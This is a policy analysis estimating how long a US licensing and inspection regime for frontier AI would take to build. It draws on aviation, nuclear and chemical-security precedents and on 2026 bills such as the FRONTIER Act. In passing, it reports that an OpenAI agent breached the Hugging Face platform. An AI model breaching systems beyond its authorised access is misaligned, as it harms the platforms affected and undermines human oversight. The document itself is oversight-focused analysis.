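# How Long It Would Take to Build a Licensing and Inspection Regime for Frontier AI

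## What a licensing regime consists of and how its build time is measured

Under a licensing regime for frontier AI, a company must get the government's permission before it trains or releases one of the most capable general AI models. The regime consists of the laws that require this and an agency to administer them. Drug makers, nuclear operators and banks already operate under similar regimes. The idea became prominent in the AI debate in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the development of advanced AI. Senators from both parties then proposed their own versions.

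Build time here runs from a government's decision to create a licensing regime to the first license it has reason to trust. An agency could print a certificate in its first week, but checking an application, testing the model and carrying out an inspection would take much longer. Published guesses at how much longer are loose. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, estimates that setting up the agency, the eligibility criteria and the testing standards would take "months, if not years". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), allows "years or decades", though for a larger project that includes an international inspectorate and a treaty on chips. Both are judgments about a whole system, and their ranges are too wide for planning a budget or a pause.

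### What a license adds to filing, reporting and auditing

Northmoor, an invented company, plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is above the 10^26 threshold that both the FRONTIER Act (a House bill on frontier AI oversight) and a failed Utah bill use to identify the largest developers, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a report from the trade news site Broadband Breakfast.

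Under a registration duty, Northmoor sends the government a form describing the planned training run, perhaps pays a fee, and starts training without needing approval. In the law-review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, liken registration to ticking a box: the government learns who is doing what and can punish a company that fails to file.

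A reporting duty applies later, when something goes wrong. If a model that Northmoor has sold to customers breaks into a hospital's servers, Northmoor must tell the agency within a set time. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would set that time at 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

In an audit, an outsider checks Northmoor's records and models against written requirements. Companies also audit themselves, but "audit" here means an independent one. Guha and colleagues, borrowing from financial accounting, count an auditor as independent only if the audited company pays it nothing beyond the audit fee. An auditor who finds a fault reports it, but Northmoor can carry on unless someone has a separate power to stop it.

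The government has to make the case for using an emergency stop order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the standard in a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic has circulated in Congress. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only certain causes of harm would count, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

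Under a licensing regime, the law forbids Northmoor's training run until Northmoor has applied, shown that it meets the standard and received permission. The agency can refuse permission, attach conditions to it or later withdraw it. If the agency does nothing, Northmoor must wait, whereas training would go ahead under a law that only required Northmoor to file, report or submit to audit, or that only let the agency issue stop orders.

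This difference in the default makes build time matter much more for a license than for the other instruments. Three employees can run a registry badly with little effect on the industry, but three employees in charge of licenses will either bring frontier development to a standstill or approve applications without reading them.

Official names don't reliably show which instruments are licenses, so the test is whether the government has to give its approval. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies act, defines "license" broadly enough to include some registrations, charters and memberships (U.S. Code, 2020). The Environmental Protection Agency's pesticide "registration" is effectively a license, because the agency approves a product only after weighing its costs and benefits in detail, as Guha and colleagues point out.

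By that test the United States had no federal license for AI developers in early December 2026. The nearest thing to one was Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act, which would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and high-risk systems to be approved before release. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes it as a framework that she had not yet introduced as a bill. More modest measures had not got far either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was back under revision by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), with a new Democratic Congress due in January and a Republican still in the White House.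 Europe, China and several US states do require developers to file documents or undergo audits. Britain had promised but not yet passed a law on frontier development when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed its record.

### The six components

Guha and colleagues write that a licensing body has to define criteria, approve applications, watch for violations and revoke licenses. Building one therefore requires legal authority, rules, a registry, inspectors, evaluation procedures and money.

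A licensing regime needs a law that prohibits unlicensed activity, creates an agency to administer the prohibition, and gives it the power to refuse licenses, enter premises and punish violations. In the United States, that law must also survive court challenges. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine model licensing under the Constitution and conclude that the First Amendment may protect some model algorithms or outputs without ruling out regulation. They also treat the limits of an agency's authority as a constraint.

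Rules turn the statute into instructions that a company can follow. They specify who needs a license, what goes into an application, and what standard the applicant must meet. Rules for AI must also specify how much an update can change a model before the developer has to apply again, because developers frequently alter deployed models, whereas a reactor design stays the same for decades.

With a registry, the agency knows which developers, models and large computing sites exist, and therefore who has failed to apply for a license. The registry is reliable only if the agency checks it. Guha and colleagues cite a sample of US clinical trials in which almost 55% violated federal reporting requirements. Late reporting could cost thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided penalizing anyone.

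Inspectors must be able to visit a site, read the logs and reach a finding that holds up if the company disputes it. Evaluation procedures must include a written, repeatable test of a model and a rule for what result passes. This may be the component with the fewest existing examples to copy, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use for a test to imitate, as a crash test imitates real collisions. As of 2024, Guha and colleagues saw no agreed standard for quantifying a property like catastrophic risk.

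A licensing agency needs money before it issues its first license. Jayapal's charter authority would be funded by charter fees, which is sensible for a regulator that already has companies to charge. A new agency has no licensees, so someone else must pay for the years of building unless the law lets the agency bill applicants in advance.

### Lead time and critical path

The lead time of a component is the calendar time from the decision to build it until it works. It can have little to do with the hours of labor involved. A public comment period can last 60 days but require almost no work from the agency while it runs. Training ten inspectors at the same time takes ten times the effort of training one, but about the same number of months.

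Lead times do not simply add up, because some work can run in parallel. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agency needs three things before it can license anyone:

- Writing the rules takes 12 months.
- Training the inspectors takes 9 months and cannot begin until the rules exist, since the rules are what the inspectors learn to enforce.
- Building a secure registry takes 15 months and can begin at once.

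Training starts only after the rules are finished, so together they take 12 + 9 = 21 months. The registry is ready in month 15 but goes unused until the agency opens in month 21. The rules and training are therefore the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

The first license comes sooner only if the agency shortens that chain. If the agency doubles the registry's budget and has it running in month 8, the first license still comes no earlier than month 21. If it saves 3 months on the rules, the date moves to month 18. The agency could also start the training in month 3 on a draft of the rules, so that rules and inspectors are both ready in month 12. That would finish the rules and training 9 months sooner, but the first license would come only 6 months sooner, because the registry, still due in month 15, would become the longest chain. The inspectors would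 also need some retraining if the final rules differed much from the draft.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Two people can correctly give build times for the same regime that differ by years, because they may count from and to different events. In a hypothetical case, a crisis occurs in month 0, and a bill is introduced in month 2 and enacted in month 14. In month 20 the agency issues its first provisional license, which temporarily lets an existing developer continue while the agency reviews its full application. The agency issues its final rule in month 32 and its first full license in month 44, and it completes its first inspection in month 48.

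| Months counted from | To first provisional license | To final rule | To first full license | To first completed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 20 | 32 | 44 | 48 |
| Bill | 18 | 30 | 42 | 46 |
| Enactment | 6 | 18 | 30 | 34 |

So the regime took six months to build, or four years.

A regime's measured build time depends on which event starts the count. The AI Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days of enactment. Its sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill was still in committee 126 days later, on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the 90-day period had not started.

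Delays at the other end are also easy to miss. New York City's law on bias audits for hiring software was due to take effect in January 2023, but Guha and colleagues recount that the city received so many comments and requests for clarification that it twice put off enforcement and did not issue the final rule until April. Even a mature regulator needs time to decide on an application. In the same article, Guha and colleagues put the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for drugs at 2.8 years from 1986 to 1992, and at 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, but they caution that reviewers may have gained some of that speed by relying on less evidence.

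For frontier AI, the most informative interval runs from enactment to the first full license backed by a completed inspection. Where an agency licenses on paper and inspects afterwards, as in the invented timeline, the interval should end at the inspection. A provisional license needs a separate date, because it can keep companies within the law after a few months while establishing almost nothing about their models. The period from crisis to enactment should also be counted separately. Its length depends on politics and can be anything from weeks to forever, so including it in the total would hide how long the regime takes to build. A government that decides today faces both periods in sequence, except where it can start work early. Officials can draft tests and train staff before a law passes, so a short interval after enactment may follow long preparation.

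### What a pause could change

A pause is a period in which law or agreement halts the training of more capable frontier models. Supporters of licensing sometimes ask for a pause to give the government time to build the regime, but this request can mean two different things.

Halting training could make the regime faster to build. Test designers would no longer have to keep up with a new model every few months, and engineers from the AI companies might be free to help write procedures or become inspectors. The first license would come sooner if this work is on the critical path, but probably not if the critical path runs through a comment period or a court case.

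It can also mean that the wait would be less dangerous, even if building the regime took just as long. The table, for example, lists 34 months from enactment to first inspection. Belfield estimated in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. At that rate, which is likely too low for 2026, a company would carry out roughly three to six runs before any inspector had finished a visit. Under a pause that everybody obeyed, it would carry out none, although the models already in use would stay in use.

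Whether a pause would speed up building the regime therefore depends on which tasks are on the critical path and whether halting training would shorten them. Whether it would make the wait safer depends instead on how dangerous the next few unlicensed models would be, whether the pause would hold, and when it would end. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists, but an agency can exist long before it has inspectors or tests. If the agency in the invented timeline opened a month after enactment and the pause ended that day, training would resume 33 months before the first completed inspection.

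## From statute to first license in earlier licensing regimes

Three American regimes have actual dates to compare with that invented timeline. Congress required licenses for aircraft and pilots in 1926 and for privately owned nuclear reactors in 1954. In 2006 it told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants. DHS approved security plans rather than licensing the plants, but the work was much the same because each approval needed a review and a site visit.

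The figures in parentheses are months since the act. The chemical figures start from October 2006, the beginning of the fiscal year covered by the spending act that contained the mandate.

| Regime | Act | First rule | First license or approval | First inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | May 1926 | December 1926 (7) | Aircraft design, March 1927 (10) | December 1926 (7) |
| Nuclear power | August 1954 | Draft, April 1955 (7); key rules complete, early 1956 (about 17) | Permit to build, May 1956 (20); license to operate, August 1957 (about 36) | No later than the license to operate (about 36) |
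| Chemical security | October 2006 | April 2007 (6) | Security plans, by December 2012 (74) | Visits before approval, fiscal 2010 (36 to 47); compliance inspections, planned for September 2013 (83) |

The order in which the three regimes issued their first rules was almost the reverse of their order by speed of approval. The chemical program issued its first rule fastest, but its approvals were by far the slowest.

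### Aviation

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. Aviation businesses had been pressing for federal safety standards, so the new regulator, the Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch, had the industry's support from the start. Its first head, William MacCracken, was a lawyer who had taught military pilots in the First World War and had been the act's main architect, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile from the Branch's successor, the Federal Aviation Administration.

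Even so, he did not take office until August 11, and he hired his first inspector, the test pilot Ralph Lockwood, only on December 6. Lockwood tested a new Stinson Detroiter the next day, more than three weeks before the country had any aviation safety rules (FAA, *The First Federal Aviation Inspector*). The "first inspection" in the table therefore relied on an experienced pilot's own judgment. Lockwood also helped draft the rules, which came out on December 31 and ran to 45 pages (General Aviation News, 2011).

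The first applicant for a type certificate, which approves an aircraft design, waited 57 days. Buhl applied on January 31, 1927, for its Airster, a three-seat open biplane, and received the certificate on March 29. The man who signed it had graduated in engineering two years earlier, according to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*.

The first pilot's license, issued on April 6, is a poorer guide to how fast the Branch worked. MacCracken received it himself after Orville Wright turned down the honor. The second went to MacCracken's deputy and the third to Lockwood, so these licenses don't show how long an ordinary pilot waited.

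*William P MacCracken Jr*, a second FAA profile, reports that the Branch had issued only 9 type certificates by the end of June 1927, but 47 a year later and 170 by mid-1929. The Branch hired 15 inspectors in its first fiscal year and hoped to have 50 in the next. Instead of employing everyone it needed, it also appointed outside doctors to examine pilots, 57 of them by the end of February 1927, according to FAA. It could do this because the country already had plenty of doctors.

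For the first ten months, then, progress depended on how quickly people could be appointed and rules drafted. The Branch did not have to work through a long queue of designs before it could issue a certificate, and the designs were simple enough for a young engineer to review in two months.

### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was already operating when Congress put it in charge of nuclear licensing. It had managed the government's monopoly on atomic technology since 1947, and that year it set up a committee of outside experts to review reactor hazards. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1954 opened the technology to private companies and required them to hold licenses.

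*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes how the AEC wrote its rules. In October 1954 the AEC put one of its lawyers, Harold Price, in charge of a task force on regulation. The agency's general manager expected the new rules to take at least "six months of solid work." Price brought the first definitions to the commissioners in December, met industry groups in March 1955 and published a draft in April, with 30 days for public comment. The AEC issued its key rules over the rest of 1955 and early 1956. One of the lawyers later recalled the overtime and the number of secretaries who resigned.

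Some of that time went into deciding who needed a license. The act covered equipment that could make or use "significant" quantities of nuclear material, and Price's staff had to define "significant" as a number. They chose 100 grams a year, then wrote exceptions for machines that this threshold would have covered unintentionally, such as ordinary industrial centrifuges. Setting a compute threshold for AI models raises the same sort of problem.

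The rules gave much less detail on how safe a reactor had to be. An applicant had to be technically and financially qualified and give "reasonable assurance" that it would follow the regulations. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the AEC judged applications case by case because the technology was too young for universal engineering standards and because the agency wanted companies to try different designs.

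That made the process depend mostly on the reviewers. When the AEC moved its hazards staff into Price's division in 1955, the group had a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within a year it had 14 professionals. One of its leaders, who was on leave from the chemical company Monsanto, continued to chair the outside safety committee while he worked for the agency, which worried some of the committee's members.

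In May 1956 the AEC gave Consolidated Edison a permit to build a reactor at Indian Point, New York. In August 1957 it issued the first license to operate a privately owned reactor, for General Electric's plant at Vallecitos, California, 14 months after construction started. Vallecitos was mainly a training and test facility (ANS Nuclear Cafe, *Friday Nuclear Matinee*, 2013). The full-sized Yankee plant in Massachusetts, one of the first proposed under the AEC's demonstration reactor program, did not start operating until 1960.

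More than a third of the 36 months to the first operating license was construction time, which no regulator could have shortened much. That time also helped the AEC, which could work on open safety questions during construction. An AI agency would not have this extra time, because frontier models already exist and their developers could apply on the day the agency opened.

The AEC's pace also had a drawback that a count of months doesn't capture. Congress had told the agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and one commissioner warned in 1955 that unnecessary regulation could kill the technology before it developed. The agency then granted a construction permit for an experimental fast-breeder reactor on Lake Erie despite its own safety committee's reservations. Walker and Wellock treat that decision as evidence that promotion could sway the AEC's judgment on safety.

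### Chemical security

Congress mandated the chemical security program in the DHS spending act for fiscal 2007. In April 2007 the department published an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. In November it added a list of 322 chemicals, with the quantity of each that would bring a plant into the program.

The rule described a long process. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, sets out the steps:

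1. A plant that holds enough of a listed chemical fills in an online screening form.
2. DHS decides whether the plant looks high-risk and gives it a preliminary tier from 1 (the highest risk) to 4.
3. The plant submits an assessment of its vulnerabilities.
4. DHS assigns a final tier or drops the plant from the program.
5. The plant writes a security plan that addresses 18 performance standards.
6. DHS reviews the plan, inspects the site, and approves the plan or sends it back.
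7. Inspectors may return later to check that the plant is following its approved plan.

Screening went quickly. DHS began reviewing forms in July 2007 and eventually received them from about 40,000 plants. By January 2013 it had identified about 4,400 as high-risk and given about 3,500 of those a final tier.

The process stalled at the plan reviews. In November 2011, more than four and a half years after the rule, the program's director admitted in an internal memorandum, soon leaked to the press, that the program had not approved a single plan. The rule set 18 performance standards, which describe a result and let the plant choose how to reach it. But nobody had written guidance on how to judge whether a plan met them, so reviewers had used them as a checklist. The director also complained that the program could not hire people with the right skills and had no process for compliance inspections.

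That autumn, DHS introduced an interim method under which reviewers began considering each plan as a whole. Specialists in physical, chemical and cyber security still read it one after another, however, and thousands of plans had to go through one quality reviewer, so any delay at that step delayed the whole process. In July 2012 DHS switched to teams that read the same plan at the same time.

DHS also had not settled how to measure risk, although the tiers depended on it. After finding wrong data in one of its models, it lowered the tier of about 250 plants in June 2011, and about 100 of them then left the program. Officials distrusted what plants reported about their own weaknesses and left those answers out of the tiering, so the model treated every plant as equally vulnerable.

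A shortage of money or staff doesn't explain the delay very well. DHS had dedicated about $442 million to the program by the end of fiscal 2012 and had authority for 242 full-time positions that year. Its field staff had grown from about 30 people on loan from another part of the department to more than 100. Sites had to be inspected before they could be approved, yet inspectors made only 3 such inspections in fiscal 2010, 6 in 2011 and 18 in 2012. In the last three months of calendar 2012, under the new method, they made 35, more than in the previous three fiscal years combined.

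By the end of that year DHS had approved 18 plans. GAO then worked out how long the rest would take. About 3,120 plants had a final tier but no reviewed plan, and officials expected to approve 30 to 40 plans a month:

- At 40 a month, 3,120 plans would take 78 months, or 6.5 years.
- At 30 a month, they would take 104 months, or 8.7 years.

GAO rounded this to 7 to 9 years, and estimated 8 to 10 years for the whole regime, including compliance inspections. The calculation left out about 900 high-risk plants that still had no final tier. Including them at the same rates gives about 8.4 to 11.2 years.

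It also relied on the officials' own forecast. Eighteen approvals in six months is 3 a month, not 30. Every approval needed a site inspection, so even the improved rate of 35 inspections a quarter would have supported only about 12 approvals a month. The Congressional Research Service (2014) noted that DHS had a record of missing its own dates for starting and finishing inspections, which gave some reason to doubt the forecast.

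DHS beat GAO's estimate. GAO reported in July 2015 that 1,727 plants had approved plans, or roughly 55 approvals a month since the end of 2012, and that about 900 plants were still waiting. DHS later cleared that backlog too. But some plants seem to have left the queue without a review, because the approved and waiting plants of 2015 add up to about 2,600, compared with 4,400 high-risk plants in January 2013. GAO calculated its estimate fairly from the rates DHS expected, but the forecast was poor because GAO assumed that neither the rate nor the number of plants would change much.

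Inspection remained slow even after approvals sped up. By July 2015, almost nine years after the statute, DHS had done compliance inspections at 83 of the 1,727 plants with approved plans, or fewer than 5%. Nearly half of the inspected plants were not fully following their plans, so an approved plan was weak evidence of how a plant was protected. GAO found that DHS had no documented procedures for dealing with noncompliant plants.

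The program took more than five years to resolve the hard questions its rule had left open, such as what counts as an adequate plan and who can judge one. In mid-2007, with those questions still open, the regime appeared to have taken six months to build.

### Provisional licenses and existing operators

A law that bans unlicensed activity from its first day would shut down every existing operator, since nobody can have a license yet. Legislators and agencies usually avoid this by letting existing operators continue for a while on easier terms. All three regimes did so in some form, which makes their licensing look faster than it was.

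The Aeronautics Branch gave aircraft owners, pilots and mechanics until March 1, 1927, to apply, then extended the deadline to May 1. Anyone who applied in time could keep operating until July 1 while the Branch considered the application, so a pilot could comply with the new law for months without an examiner seeing him fly. Those who missed the deadline faced a $500 fine.

The AEC would issue a conditional construction permit to a company that had not yet supplied all the technical information, provided that the company supplied the rest later and the reactor looked safe enough to build. The AEC's general manager told Congress in 1956 that probably every demonstration power reactor would need one for the next few years.

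DHS went further and approved plans before finishing the standard they had to meet. It had not yet decided how plants should check their staff for terrorist ties, so all 18 approvals it gave in 2012 carried a condition about those checks. It also began sending inspectors to collect missing information on site when a plant's plan still had gaps.

Suppose a new AI law lets existing developers keep operating if they apply for a license within 90 days. Northmoor files on day 80, gets a provisional license and continues its training run. On day 91, the agency can truthfully announce that every known frontier developer holds a license, although it has not tested a model or visited a site.

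With provisional licenses, the agency would still have a list of developers, a written description of what each was doing, and the power to withdraw permission, which is more than a registry gives it. But the arrangement favors companies already in the market, because a new entrant would have to wait for a full review. It also puts pressure on the agency when the provisional period runs out. If the agency has not finished its reviews, it must stop a working business, approve it anyway or extend the period, and an extension will usually be the easiest.

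Conditional permission is safest where the first stage can do little harm. An unfueled reactor cannot melt down, so the AEC could let construction begin and put off its final decision until the company wanted to load fuel. The equivalent for AI would be a conditional license to train, followed by a full review before release. That works if most of the danger comes after release. If a model could do serious damage during training or internal use, the agency would have to make its final decision before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

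### How well the comparison holds

All three regimes issued approvals. Including statutes that never produced a working regime would make the record look slower, but those are harder to find. Three cases, all American, are also too few to average. They can show what has delayed past regimes, but are not enough to estimate the odds that an AI regime would take two years rather than six.

The time needed depends heavily on the number of applicants. DHS had thousands of plants to review, whereas Belfield's 2024 estimate is that there are only a few frontier developers. GAO got its figure of 7 to 9 years by dividing a queue of 3,120 plans by a monthly rate, so it doesn't apply directly to a handful of developers. DHS's figure for a single plan is more useful. Under its improved process, a plan would take about 6 months if it was good enough the first time and up to 20 months if it had to go back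 for revision.

An AI agency could still build up a queue if each new model needed its own license. If five developers each released four major models a year (invented numbers), the agency would receive 20 applications a year. It would have about 10 applications open at any time if each took 6 months to decide, and about 33 if each took 20 months. Many of those models would be out of date before the agency decided on them.

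Frontier AI is much closer in maturity to the reactors of 1955 than to the aircraft of 1926. Biplanes were familiar machines, and reviewers knew roughly what made them crash. The chairman of the AEC's safety committee told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a reactor's hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". An AI agency without settled tests would also have to rely on judgment, or withhold licenses until the tests existed.

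Inherited staff made the most difference here. By the end of 1955 Price's division had 143 people, 58 of them at Oak Ridge, where the AEC had been licensing radioactive isotopes since the 1940s. He could also recruit reactor experts who had worked on the wartime bomb project. MacCracken could hire from a generation of military pilots. DHS started with borrowed field staff, and no one there had done the job before because it was new.

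Nuclear power is thus the closest of the three to frontier AI, with few applicants and an unsettled technology. Its regulator issued a conditional permit 20 months after the act and an operating license after 36 months, but it had already been reviewing reactor hazards for seven years before the act. A new AI agency would not have to wait 14 months for construction, though it would first have to find or train its reviewers.

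## Getting legal authority: new statutes and existing powers

The aviation, nuclear and chemical timelines each started from a law that Congress had passed. The United States has no such law for frontier AI. To license developers, the government would have to get a bill through Congress or find the power in an existing statute.

### From bill to law

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee or committees that cover its subject matter. Most bills never leave committee. A committee that wants to advance a bill usually holds a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

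The majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. A bill can pass the House with a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so a contested bill needs 60 votes in practice. Certain budget bills are exempt from this rule, but the Senate keeps most purely regulatory provisions out of them.

Both chambers then have to pass the same text. If their versions differ, they can appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, and each chamber then votes on it. The President can sign the bill or veto it, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Any bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

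Almost none of this takes long when everyone agrees. Three laws that Congress passed after a crisis give an idea of the range:

| Law | Crisis | Signed | Time from crisis to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | November 19, 2001 | 69 days |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (corporate accounting) | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2, 2001 | July 30, 2002 | 240 days |
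| Dodd-Frank Act (financial regulation) | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | July 21, 2010 | 674 days |

The Senate passed its aviation bill 100–0 one month after the attacks. More than half of the 69 days came after that vote, largely because the two chambers disagreed about whether airport screeners should be federal employees. This dispute about the agency's design delayed the law by several weeks, even though nobody opposed the law's purpose.

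It took a second scandal to get the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed. The House had passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate had not yet voted on its own when the telecoms company WorldCom admitted on June 25 that it had misreported billions of dollars of expenses. President Bush signed the law 35 days later.

Dodd-Frank is probably the best guide to a licensing law for AI, because it also gave regulators broad new powers over a rich industry with strong views about the details. The Treasury published its plan nine months after Lehman failed, and Congress took another 13 months to pass a law. Democrats held the White House and both chambers, yet the final Senate vote was only 60–39, with three Republicans in favor.

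Supporters of an AI law will find it harder to get enough votes in 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill and every member voted, supporters would still need 4 Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

All three crises in the table led to a law, but many crises don't, so 674 days isn't an upper limit. By December 1, 2026, no frontier safety bill had reached the House floor. That was 133 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, nearly twice as long as the aviation law took in total.

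### The federal attempt in 2026

Work on the main federal bill began before the breach. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft. Two more members from each party joined them on the 269-page draft (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Besides frontier safety, it covered school curricula, layoff notices and liquid cooling for computers. Five days later, Trahan said something had to happen that year, but "I can't speculate on how long it's going to take" (Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026).

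A single bill that broad could have gone to as many as eight House committees. To avoid this, the sponsors split the package into 11 bills and sent each to the committee for its subject, as Saxena reported. Over the summer, the House Science Committee approved the ones it received.

The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. Even this narrower bill went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

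The Democrats' victory in the November 3 elections changed the bargaining. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill, but ten days later she had still not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues recount a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

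The main dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite would displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. This should help her with Democrats such as Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, who would reject a federal ceiling on state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast. But a uniform national standard was a large part of what the July bill offered industry and Republicans, whose votes she would need in the Senate.

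The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill is evidence that preemption alone can defeat a proposal. The dispute over preemption could delay the start of inspector training, even though it has nothing to do with how inspectors would examine a model.

H.R. 9925 will die unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce the text, but it would need a new bill number and new committee referrals. If the new Congress then took 13 months, as Congress did in 2009 and 2010 to get from the Treasury's plan to Dodd-Frank, the law would pass around February 2028. That is a rough guess, and optimistic for a divided government, but another incident on the scale of WorldCom could bring the date much closer.

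### What the FRONTIER Act would create

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would license the auditors who assess AI developers, not the developers themselves.

Most of the work would fall to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment the Under Secretary would have to issue three rules through notice and comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a draft and answers the public's objections before it finishes. Whether 180 days is enough is a separate question. The rules would cover:

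- the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework, its written plan for managing catastrophic risks
- the licensing and oversight of independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would assess developers
- which changes to a model or a framework are big enough to trigger new duties

The duties depend on a developer's size. Suppose that over the past three years Northmoor has spent $2 billion on AI development and earned $300 million in revenue. That makes it a "large" frontier developer, because the bill's minimums are $1 billion in spending and $50 million in revenue. Northmoor would have to register, publish a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework.

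The registration clause requires a filing rather than government approval, although it is worded like a license. From one year after enactment, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary could not refuse Northmoor on the grounds that its model looked dangerous.

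If Northmoor's spending passed $10 billion and its revenue passed $5 billion, it would become a "very large" developer and would have to hire an IVO. The IVO would need a license, which the Under Secretary could refuse or revoke. The IVO would judge whether the benefits of Northmoor's models outweigh their catastrophic risks, considering how likely and how large each is.

If the IVO found that they didn't, it would recommend corrections. Northmoor would have 14 days to describe its response and could continue training in the meantime. The IVO would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours only if it judged the risk imminent. The Under Secretary's rules would also have to specify when corrections are mandatory, which could make the assessments considerably stronger. But no official would have to approve a model before Northmoor trained or released it.

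The IVO system could also take longer to start than the 180-day deadlines suggest. The bill sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO, so the second step here is an assumption:

1. The Under Secretary issues the IVO rules by month 6.
2. The first IVO with room for a client gets its license in month 12, if applications and review take six months.
3. Very large developers have up to a year after that to hire an IVO, which takes them to month 24.
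4. The IVO must report at least every six months, so the first report is due by month 30.

A developer could hire an IVO sooner, and the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time after that. But an administration could meet every deadline in the bill and still have no independent report on any model for two and a half years.

The bill would let the government move much faster in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, using the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's draft bill. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding each time.

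This order would not need a judge's approval first, unlike the stop order in Anthropic's draft. But if the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. That burden matters most when neither side has much evidence about a new kind of model, because the FRONTIER Act would let the developer train a model that a licensing law would block.

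### Setting up the office

Nearly everything in the bill depends on the Under Secretary, but the post is set out only in the list of definitions. Critics have pointed out that no section establishes an office or gives it special hiring powers. The bill also appropriates no money.

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which should save time because confirmation can take months. But somebody would still have to choose the person, hire the staff and find them a budget while the 180 days were running.

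The June draft was more careful on this point. It had a full section on a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which allowed 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint a director. Commerce already runs a center of that name, CAISI, which tests models but has no licensing power, so the work in those 60 days would mostly have been to give an existing office a basis in statute.

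A separate bill, H.R. 9363, keeps that approach. The House Science Committee's June 22 *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give Commerce 60 days to establish a similar center and three months from enactment to appoint its director. The bill authorizes $20 million a year and lets Commerce hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service pay rules.

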